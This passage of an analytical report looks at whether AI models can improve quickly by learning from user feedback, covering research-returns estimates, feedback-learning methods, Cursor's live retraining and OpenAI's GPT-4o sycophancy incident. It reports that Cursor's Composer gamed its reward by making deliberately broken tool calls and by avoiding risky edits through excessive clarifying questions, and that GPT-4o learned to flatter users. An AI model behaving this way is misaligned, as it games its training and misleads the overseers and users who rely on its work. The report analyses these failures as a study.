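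The first few of the thirteen doublings could come quickly, but each would still take twice as long as the one before. Pooling could raise p only if it also changed an exponent, for example by strengthening positive transfer, which would raise g.

### The parameter r

Economists who model a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software with little growth in hardware, use a parameter that works just like p. This parameter, called r or the returns to research effort, is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If doubling the effort quadruples the quality, r is 2.

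The usual starting point is an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software quality and E is research effort. β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ reflects how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so E rises in proportion to A. Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

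To turn this into the bookkeeping equation, let A^β play the part of accumulated experience. Then a is 1/β, b + g is λ, and p is λ/β, which is r. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, expresses the result in percentages: each 1% of additional cumulative research changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent. In the bookkeeping model, each 1% of additional experience changes it by p − 1 percent. (Ord uses the letter r for something slightly different, the exponent 1 + λ − β, though the threshold is still 1.)

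Researchers estimate r by comparing past progress in software with the growth of research effort. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated r at about 1.2, with about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first, after an initial boost from automation. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Tadepalli instead compared growth in AI efficiency, mainly how cheaply a model can do a fixed task, with growth in laboratory staff.

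| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli also lists an older estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. In Tadepalli's model, AI must also take over research tasks fast enough. The central estimate for this condition is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw on noisy historical data.

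Small differences in r matter a lot. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and no other bottleneck appears, progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will run into computational and physical limits.

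The bottlenecks could also limit growth from the start. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that an explosion is possible only if research labour can substitute for computing power. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one standard assumption about how labour and computing power combine, all their estimates should be divided by three, which puts every one below 1. Forethought is more optimistic overall, but accepts that r might halve if many past improvements worked only because training runs were growing.

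These estimates of r could also be too low. Chan and colleagues point out that most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining, and that one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration in AI progress would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising.

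None of these figures estimates p for a model that learns at work. When software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they can start on the next improvement immediately. The developer of the bookkeeping assistant can also run twice as many copies, but they will learn little until more firms hand over their books and more accountants correct the mistakes.

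## How much a model can learn from its users' reactions

When an accountant does respond to a mistake, how much the bookkeeping assistant can learn depends on the form of the response. Suppose the assistant again books the freight on a container of chairs as a shipping expense. The accountant might respond in any of five ways, each of which gives the developer something different to train on.

| Reaction | Example | What the developer can train on |
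|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The accountant approves the entry unchanged | The entry, as an example to imitate |
| Edit | The accountant moves the freight into stock | A worse and a better version of the same entry |
| Follow-up message | The accountant writes that inbound freight belongs in stock | The correction and perhaps the reason for it |
| Rating | The accountant clicks a thumbs-down button | A low reward for the entry |
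| Later outcome | An auditor finds the stock undervalued nine months later | A low reward for the whole set of accounts |

### Why the signal is weak

Most of the time, users don't react. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers also used a model to classify the mood of each developer's next message, and this gave a signal in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. Users of a 2022 chatbot from Meta reacted more often, liking 3.4–4% of its turns and disliking about 3% (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022). *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Of those who never rated answers, about a third didn't know they could, and about a quarter lacked the time or interest. Silence is also hard to interpret,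 since an accountant may approve an entry without comment because it is right or because the workday is over.

The most reliable reactions tend to come last. An auditor's finding is better evidence than an accountant's glance at the screen, but it arrives nine months later, when the developer may already have replaced the model that made the mistake. The new model may book freight correctly but make a different error that nobody will discover until the next audit.

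Long tasks create a further problem, because one verdict has to cover many steps. If the assistant closes a month's accounts and the accountant rejects them, the fault may lie in one currency conversion among several hundred correct entries. A single low reward doesn't identify it. Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast site describes how much a model learns from a given amount of computation as the product of two terms:

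bits per unit of computation = samples per unit of computation × bits per sample

A model gets little information per token (a word or piece of a word) when it must write tens of thousands of tokens to earn one reward. A yes or no after 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, whereas in pretraining every token provides a signal. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that the move to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. But some bits are more useful than others, and learning that a month's accounts balanced may be more useful than learning the next word of a web page.

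Users can also be wrong. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be happy with a subtly incorrect answer, or annoyed by a correct one they don't understand. When crowdworkers reviewed users' reactions to BlenderBot 3, they disagreed with 30% of the likes and 21% of the dislikes. The crowdworkers will have made mistakes too, but this much disagreement shows that a single click is unreliable.

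Neither the people who react nor their reactions are a random sample. In the Google study, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, so unhappy users produced more text to learn from. Developers who later stopped using the tool had been somewhat more negative beforehand, so a company that learns only from its current customers gets less feedback from dissatisfied users.

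Praise can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two public collections of conversations: WildChat, from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS, from a site where people compare models. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its rules and congratulated it when it did.

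Some users will try to shape the model deliberately. For example, a software vendor might praise every answer that recommends its product. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could lastingly change a feedback-trained model's answers to everyone.

### What a yes or no is worth

Information theory sets a ceiling on what a rating can carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share p of reactions is positive, the average reaction carries

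H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If users accept half of the assistant's entries (p = 0.5), a reaction provides 1 bit of information on average, the maximum. If they accept 90%, the average falls to about 0.47 bits, because most reactions only confirm what the developer expected. At 99%, it is about 0.08 bits. So as the assistant improves, it learns less from the average yes or no, unless it moves on to harder work.

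Mistakes reduce the figure further. If a quarter of reactions are wrong, close to the rate of disagreement over BlenderBot 3, even an evenly split yes-or-no reaction carries at most 0.19 bits of information about whether the answer was correct.

The developer must also find out whether an update has helped. Suppose the old version succeeds at 50% of its tasks and the new one at 51%. In a small sample, luck can easily produce or hide a difference of that size. A standard formula gives the number of results needed from each version:

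n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (the power). To detect a rise from 50% to 51%, the developer needs about 40,000 results per version, or 80,000 in all.

How long that takes depends almost entirely on the length of the task. The table compares 10,000 copies of an assistant, each doing tasks that last a week, with a product that makes 100 million short suggestions a day. Both divide their work equally between the two versions.

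| Change in success rate | Results per version | 10,000 copies on week-long tasks | 100 million suggestions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 1 week | under 1 second |
| 50% to 51% | 40,000 | 8 weeks | 70 seconds |
| 50% to 51%, a quarter of reactions wrong | 160,000 | 7 months | 5 minutes |
| 50% to 50.1% | 3.9 million | 15 years | 2 hours |

These times assume that every task gets a reaction. If people rated tasks as rarely as Google's developers rated turns, the 70 seconds would become about three hours and the eight weeks would become about 26 years. But people who have delegated a week's work are much more likely to say how it went.

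This calculation applies to detecting an improvement, not to learning itself. The assistant can learn where freight belongs from one clear sentence, and confirming that it now books freight correctly doesn't take 40,000 results. Large samples matter when an update slightly changes thousands of behaviours and the developer wants to know whether the overall effect is an improvement. The developer can also run both versions on stored tasks with known answers, which is quicker if those tasks resemble the real work. But where users' verdicts are the only test, a developer can refine short suggestions thousands of times while checking one small improvement in week-long work.

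### What users write

Written feedback can carry more information than a binary rating, which holds at most one bit. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), found feedback in 485 of 1,000 WildChat conversations that had more than one turn. In the LMSYS dataset, the average passage of feedback was 52.5 tokens long. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a passage of that length holds about 200 bits, as much as all the ratings that 372 Google developers gave in nine weeks. Many of those bits only reflect the user's choice of words, but a user can identify the mistake, the remedy and the reason in a single sentence.

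Whether models can learn from such comments is disputed. Liu and colleagues took 20,000 conversations in which users had expressed dissatisfaction and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write better answers. In one condition it read the user's complaint first, and in the other it saw only the original question. They trained two small models on the new answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, including the complaints helped in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it hurt in all four. This may be because WildBench's instructions are already clear, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows explicit instructions less closely.

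Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but the usual way of measuring its value is faulty. They asked models to revise 1,000 answers that real users had criticised, with and without the criticism. Gemini-3-Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the criticism and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 26% to 53%.

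They then took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, which revision was better. It chose the corrected one only 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's. In a related test, Gemini-3-Flash judged less accurately on problems it had been unable to fix without help. If this is common, a developer that relies on an AI judge to approve updates will sometimes reject those that correct mistakes its model could not fix without feedback.

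The figures for real conversations are uncertain because another model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's. In a second experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted the errors themselves, and agreement was much better. Feedback in that experiment raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

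Comparing the two models also gives some evidence about g, the exponent for how much more a better assistant learns from each correction. The small model gained more percentage points from feedback, but the large model eliminated a larger share of its remaining failures, 63% in the real conversations against the small model's 36%. This hints that stronger models make better use of a correction, but the comparison covers only a single revision made with the comment in view, not a lasting change to the model.

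Feedback from one user also doesn't always apply to others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to make all pasta vegan would serve most people worse. Their automatic filter classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to all users who ask the same question, and they used only that part in their experiment on real conversations.

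### Learning from the next message

Three methods published in 2026 try to turn written feedback into lasting changes to a model's weights. The simplest comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. It relies on the fact that a model can often correct itself once a user complains, and trains the model to behave that way before the complaint. The method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself:

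1. The model answers a request, and the user sends another message.
2. The same model reads the original request again, this time with the user's later message included as a hint.
3. For each token of the original answer, the method compares the probability that the model gives it with and without the hint.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

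The comparison in the third step is a logarithm:

A = log [probability with the hint ÷ probability without it]

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies with YES and a short explanation, and the user objects. Suppose the model gave the word after YES a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.05 after reading the objection. Then A is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. Each token gets its own score, which also eases the credit problem. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing.

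Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which yielded about 50,000 exchanges. The conversations came from a version of the data that keeps only the roughly 3% richest in feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Its knowledge and mathematics scores also rose slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, going from 37.9% to 46.1%, but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding questions.

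Unfiltered conversations also worked, though less well. Qwen3-8B reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval and 84.5% on IFEval, and lost 0.6 points on the difficult questions. As a check, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the conversations, and its AlpacaEval score fell by half. The improvement therefore came from the users' reactions rather than the answers, which older GPT models had written.

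The method picks up personal style much faster. With a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers, a judge considering only style preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. This fits Nesov's suggestion that early continual learning might stay shallow. The method also cannot tell an honest correction from an attempt at manipulation.

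### Deciding where a lesson applies

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the vegan pasta problem by sorting feedback before the model learns from it. Suppose the accountant writes: "Freight belongs in stock. I'd like the totals in bold. Also, draft a reminder to the supplier." The model splits this message into three points and compares each with the original task. The freight rule is a "Fix", because every correct answer must follow it. Bold totals are a "Spec", an optional refinement that suits some cases. The reminder is "Null", because it is a separate request, and the model learns nothing from it.

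Each kind of point then has its own route into the system:

1. One small set of added weights, the Generalist, learns the Fixes through a version of self-distillation. An extra term in the training keeps its behaviour close to the original model's.
2. A second set, the Specialist, learns from the Specs. It reads the task and the Generalist's answer, and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a specific refinement.
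3. If the Specialist suggests something, the Generalist revises its answer once.

Li and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Qwen3-8B's IFEval score rose from 82.55% to 86.44% and its AlpacaEval score from 44.51% to 47.68%, while its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The Specialist also had to learn when to leave an answer alone. When the researchers trained it only on cases that called for a refinement, the IFEval score dropped to 72.18%, about ten points below the untrained model's.

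Li and colleagues also ran Kleine Buening's method on the same data, and it made Qwen3-8B worse, lowering its IFEval score to 79.82% and its AlpacaEval score to 41.76%. This conflicts with the original results, but the comparison isn't exact. Li and colleagues selected different conversations and trained only a small set of added weights, and the two papers reported different scores for the model even before training. They also had an interest in their own method winning. Still, Kleine Buening and colleagues reported gains of only one to three points for this model, and a change in setup was enough to turn those gains into losses.

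The sorting also shows that little of what users write supports a general lesson. For Qwen3-8B, 19.4% of the points in real feedback were Fixes, 42.9% were Specs and 37.7% were Null. A separate model then judged whether feedback was relevant, well supported, specific and possible to act on. Feedback from real users met all four conditions in 50.4% of tasks, compared with 97.0% for simulated users, who were played by another AI model. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate what a model would learn from real ones.

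Even with such cooperative users, keeping the feedback outside the model's weights did not help on new tasks. Li and colleagues tested six systems that stored past exchanges or notes and looked them up when needed. With each one, the model's average score fell slightly below its starting point, while the selective method raised Qwen3-8B's average from 49.17 to 55.85. External memory may do better when the same client returns with the same kind of invoice, but this test did not measure that.

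### Repeating the loop

The third method, from Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, comes closest to the complete loop:

1. The model attempts a series of tasks and receives a description of what happened, with no score.
2. It reads through 15 to 50 of these attempts and writes general lessons.
3. A frozen copy of the model receives the lessons. The model itself answers without them, and training pulls its answers towards what the frozen copy would have produced.
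4. The updated model collects new attempts, and the process repeats.

The tasks were two small puzzle games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, it had to cross a three-by-three grid without falling into a hole. In Sokoban, it had to push one box to a target on a six-by-six grid. Each game lasted at most five turns. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion weights.

After the first round, a 4-billion-weight model's success rate at Sokoban rose from 7.5% to 21.4%. The model reached 18.2% when it was shown the lessons without any training. When Dong and colleagues replaced the lessons with raw records of earlier games, training raised the rate only to 7.8%. At Frozen Lake, the smallest model improved from 7.3% to 31.1% with lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a larger model. This is a reason for caution about pooling, since a lesson that suits one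 model may be less useful to another.

These are large gains from text alone, but they required a lot of experience. The smallest model trained on about 1,280 games per round, on a board with nine squares. The feedback was also much better than most users provide, because it was always immediate and accurate about whether a move had hit a wall or reached the goal.

Performance continued to improve over two or three rounds. Within each round, it levelled off as lessons filled the model's context. Absorbing them into the weights made room for new ones, and the next round started from a higher level. By the third round, the smallest model's answers were also about 30% shorter. Dong and colleagues describe the process as a virtuous cycle in which better models have better experiences. Their results show that the cycle can repeat, but two or three rounds are too few to show whether it speeds up.

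Li and colleagues compared rounds more clearly by dividing a set of training tasks into two equal batches. Qwen3-8B learned from the first batch, and the updated model then attempted the second and learned from a simulated user's reactions. The table shows how much the average score on a fixed set of new tasks rose after each batch.

| Method | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating rewritten answers | +0.58 | +0.33 |
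| Self-distillation from whole messages | +0.88 | +0.50 |
| Selective learning | +3.91 | +1.78 |

Every method gained about half as much from the second batch as from the first. If the first batch had made the model a much faster learner, the second should have helped more. This suggests diminishing returns, but the evidence isn't strong, because it comes from two rounds with one small model, and equal gains in test score may not be equally hard to achieve.

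### What remains untested

All three methods used models with at most 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A larger model might make better use of each comment, as Gemini-3-Flash did when revising answers, or it might have already learned most of what ordinary users could teach it. The two methods that learned from real conversations used about 15,000 examples each. A large product could gather that many within minutes, but the published results don't show whether a thousand times more examples would produce much larger gains or mostly teach the model the same things again.

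The tasks were also short. A chat reply or a five-move game has few steps that could account for its success or failure. None of the experiments involved longer work such as a week of bookkeeping, where one wrong entry can stay hidden among hundreds of right ones and useful feedback may arrive months later. Learning on the job would have most of its economic value in longer work, but the feedback there is weakest.

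Finally, no live users reacted to the updated models. The real conversations were old ones with GPT models, and the feedback in the repeated rounds came from games or simulated users. Real accountants might leave after a bad update, or trust an improved model so much that they stop checking its entries. Either way, the model would receive fewer corrections just when its improvement was supposed to speed up. Commercial products that retrain on their customers' behaviour come closer to a live test.

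## What products have gained by retraining on user behaviour

The best-documented examples of retraining on live user behaviour come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor retrains two of its models several times a day on how programmers react to them. One model makes short suggestions as people type, and the other carries out whole programming tasks.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

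The typing model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it if the model is confident enough. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs on every keystroke and cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

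Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

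Training then applies a rule called a policy gradient:

change in weights ∝ average of (reward × the direction that makes that suggestion more likely)

Cursor trains Tab, its code-suggestion model, on programmers' reactions, making accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. Averaging over these reactions gives a reliable update only if the suggestions came from the version being trained (on-policy data). After an update, the reactions already collected belong to an older version, so Cursor has to release the new one and collect programmers' reactions to it. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

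The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Suppose programmers used to accept 25 of every 100 suggestions. In the same situations, they would now see 79, still accept about 25, and reject about 54 instead of 75.

That change helps anyone who looks at these suggestions all day, but it mostly consists of leaving out bad ones, which a separate filter can also do. GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, seems to have had such a filter in 2022. Jackson and colleagues cite an analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The Tab result is good evidence that a company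 can update a model on live reactions a dozen times a day, but much weaker evidence that the model became better at programming.

### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job. It reads and edits files, runs commands and responds to follow-up messages. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company had extended its live training to this model. Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated sessions, but it is easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Real sessions avoid the problem. Each round has five steps:

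1. *Collection.* Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, across billions of tokens.
2. *Reward.* A data pipeline turns those responses into reward signals.
3. *Update.* Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. *Testing.* The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. This is meant to catch any serious loss of ability.
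5. *Release.* If the results are good, users get the new version and the next round begins.

A round takes about five hours. Because the signal is noisy, each update needs a large batch of sessions, and one programmer's correction has very little effect on its own. Ashvin Nair, a machine-learning researcher at Cursor, hopes for models that can learn from a single mistake. The podcast Latent Space summarises his view as a prediction that the next big change in AI will be models that encounter a bug or mistake once and permanently retain what they learned.

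Cursor ran an A/B test of the live training on Composer 1.5, in which different users get different versions of a product. The table gives the published changes and applies them to invented starting values to show their size, on the assumption that the changes are relative to the starting values.

| Measure | Reported change | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% | 80% becomes 81.8% |
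| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | 8% becomes 7.75% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% | 60 seconds becomes 54 |

Differences this small can be real. Detecting a fall from 8% to 7.75% takes about 180,000 responses per version, by the standard formula for comparing two rates, and a popular product can collect that many quickly. But Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, test length or margin of error. They also chose which measures to publish, and all three improved.

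They don't say how many rounds of training produced these gains either, and this is the most important missing number for the question of runaway improvement. If each round had raised the survival of edits by 2.28%, a model starting at 80% would have reached 100% in ten rounds, or about two days. If the gain took a hundred rounds, each contributed about 0.02% on average. The number of rounds alone would not show whether later rounds added more than earlier ones.

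The rounds may also get longer as the agent improves. Most sessions are still short, so Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on the next version of Composer, said the company was trying to shorten the cycle but would eventually have to lengthen it again for this reason. The model would then have to learn more from each reaction to make up for the longer wait.

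### How Composer exploited its reward

Composer twice learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first time involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw away any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these never led to a negative reward.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of success is worth

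0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A broken tool call scored zero, which was better than the −0.6 for an honest attempt at such a task. Training kept making honest attempts less likely but never penalised broken calls, so broken calls could take their place. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some of these questions would have been useful, because requests can be ambiguous. But the reward did nothing to discourage asking too often, and without intervention the rate of editing would have collapsed. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

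Tab's simplified reward intentionally gives a zero for showing nothing. The equivalent zero in Composer's reward was a loophole, because the agent could get it by avoiding risky edits. This also limits what the A/B results can prove, since an agent that avoids risky edits will have a larger share of its remaining edits survive, and it may respond faster too. Cursor caught the problem, so it does not necessarily explain the published gains, but edit survival is a poor measure of ability unless the number and difficulty of the edits stay the same.

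Jackson and colleagues argue that live training strengthens a model's incentive to cheat but also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and will object, so each exploit reveals a flaw in the training system. The argument has some merit, but in the editing case the company's monitoring, not user complaints, revealed the problem. Although the training loop ran every five hours, engineers in both cases still had to work out what had gone wrong and rewrite the rules.

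### Compared with training before release

Composer 2, which Cursor also released in March 2026, shows how much more the company gained from other kinds of training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. It first continued pretraining the model on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks that copied real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. The table shows the scores Cursor measured with its own setup.

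| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (starting point) | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |

The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, which is Cursor's own test. On the two public tests, Kimi's developer reports that its model scores 50.8 on Terminal-Bench and 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, both higher than Cursor measured. Using those scores reduces Composer 2's lead to 11 points on Terminal-Bench and less than one point on SWE-bench Multilingual.

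The 25-point gain in test scores and the 2.28% improvement in user reactions are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Still, live training made existing users slightly happier, while the other kind of training turned a model that solved about a third of Cursor's test tasks into one that solved well over half. Part of the difference is that Cursor starts live training after other training has already made the easiest improvements. Cassano pointed out that live training can't create a good model from scratch, because users won't work with a bad one and so won't give it feedback.

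Simulation also gives a more precise signal. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that helped Cursor run the training, explained in the same interview that the model can attempt a simulated task 16 or even 128 times. If it succeeds in 2 of 16 attempts, the average score is 0.125, so each success scores 0.875 above the average and training can reinforce whatever was different about it. If it succeeds in 14, each success scores only 0.125 above the average, because the task was easy. A user normally gives the model one attempt, so the developer can't tell a skilful success from an easy one. A failed experiment in simulation also wastes only computing time, instead of driving users away.

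Cassano called live training "pretty inefficient" currently, partly because processors sit idle while the company waits for users to react. Dzhulgakov described it as a small addition to other training, and Cassano hoped it would one day be a larger one.

Cursor's later announcements don't show that this has happened. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that model's improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass again. One of the new learning methods resembles the self-distillation of Kleine Buening and colleagues, except that Cursor writes the hints instead of taking them from users.

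In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI released a broader model, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, much of it showing how developers work with agents. This pools experience on a very large scale, but as training material for a new model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes that model's gains to a larger starting model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours. None of the three announcements gives a figure for the live loop, so its total gain over months of updates is unpublished. CursorBench scores cannot be used to track that gain, because the company keeps replacing the test with harder versions.

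User feedback may matter more as a guide to what a model should practise than as training data. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Lee Robinson (2026), who works on model behaviour at Cursor, divides the company's process into an outer loop of user feedback and A/B tests and an inner loop of evaluations and difficult training tasks. Users' complaints reveal a weakness, and the company then builds tests and tasks that address it. A hundred complaints about the same kind of bug provide little data for a weight update, but they may be enough for an engineer to decide which ten thousand practice problems to generate. Robinson thinks the "massive speed-ups" will come from the inner loop.

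### When users reward flattery

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows what can happen when users reward the wrong thing. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

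The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. But it called its assessment early and published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

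OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A small A/B test suggested that users liked it, and the company gave that result more weight than the testers' concerns. In hindsight, the A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people reward agreeable answers during training, they will probably also prefer the more agreeable model in a test.

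Cursor's argument that real users expose a cheating model is weaker for advice than for code. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether the code runs, but someone who receives bad advice along with a compliment may be pleased with it for months and may never trace the harm back to the conversation.

The update was one of a handful of major updates OpenAI made to GPT-4o in about a year, not part of a continuous loop, which made it easier to undo. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about another day. In the two days of monitoring before the rollback, a five-hour loop would have completed nine or ten rounds, and the later ones would have learned from people's reactions to an already flattering model. OpenAI has since said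 it will treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

### Advertising and recommendations

Advertising and recommendation systems have learned from user behaviour for far longer than chatbots, and they have some of the clearest signals and largest audiences in computing. In the 2014 paper *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*, Xinran He and colleagues found that retraining the prediction model every day instead of every week reduced its error by about 1%. As with Composer, a better design helped more than faster updates. Combining two kinds of model reduced the error by more than 3% compared with either alone.

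Advertisements and people's interests change, so a model that stops learning becomes less accurate by the day. Much of the 1% gain from frequent retraining comes from preventing this decline, so the system can update every day for years without becoming much more accurate.

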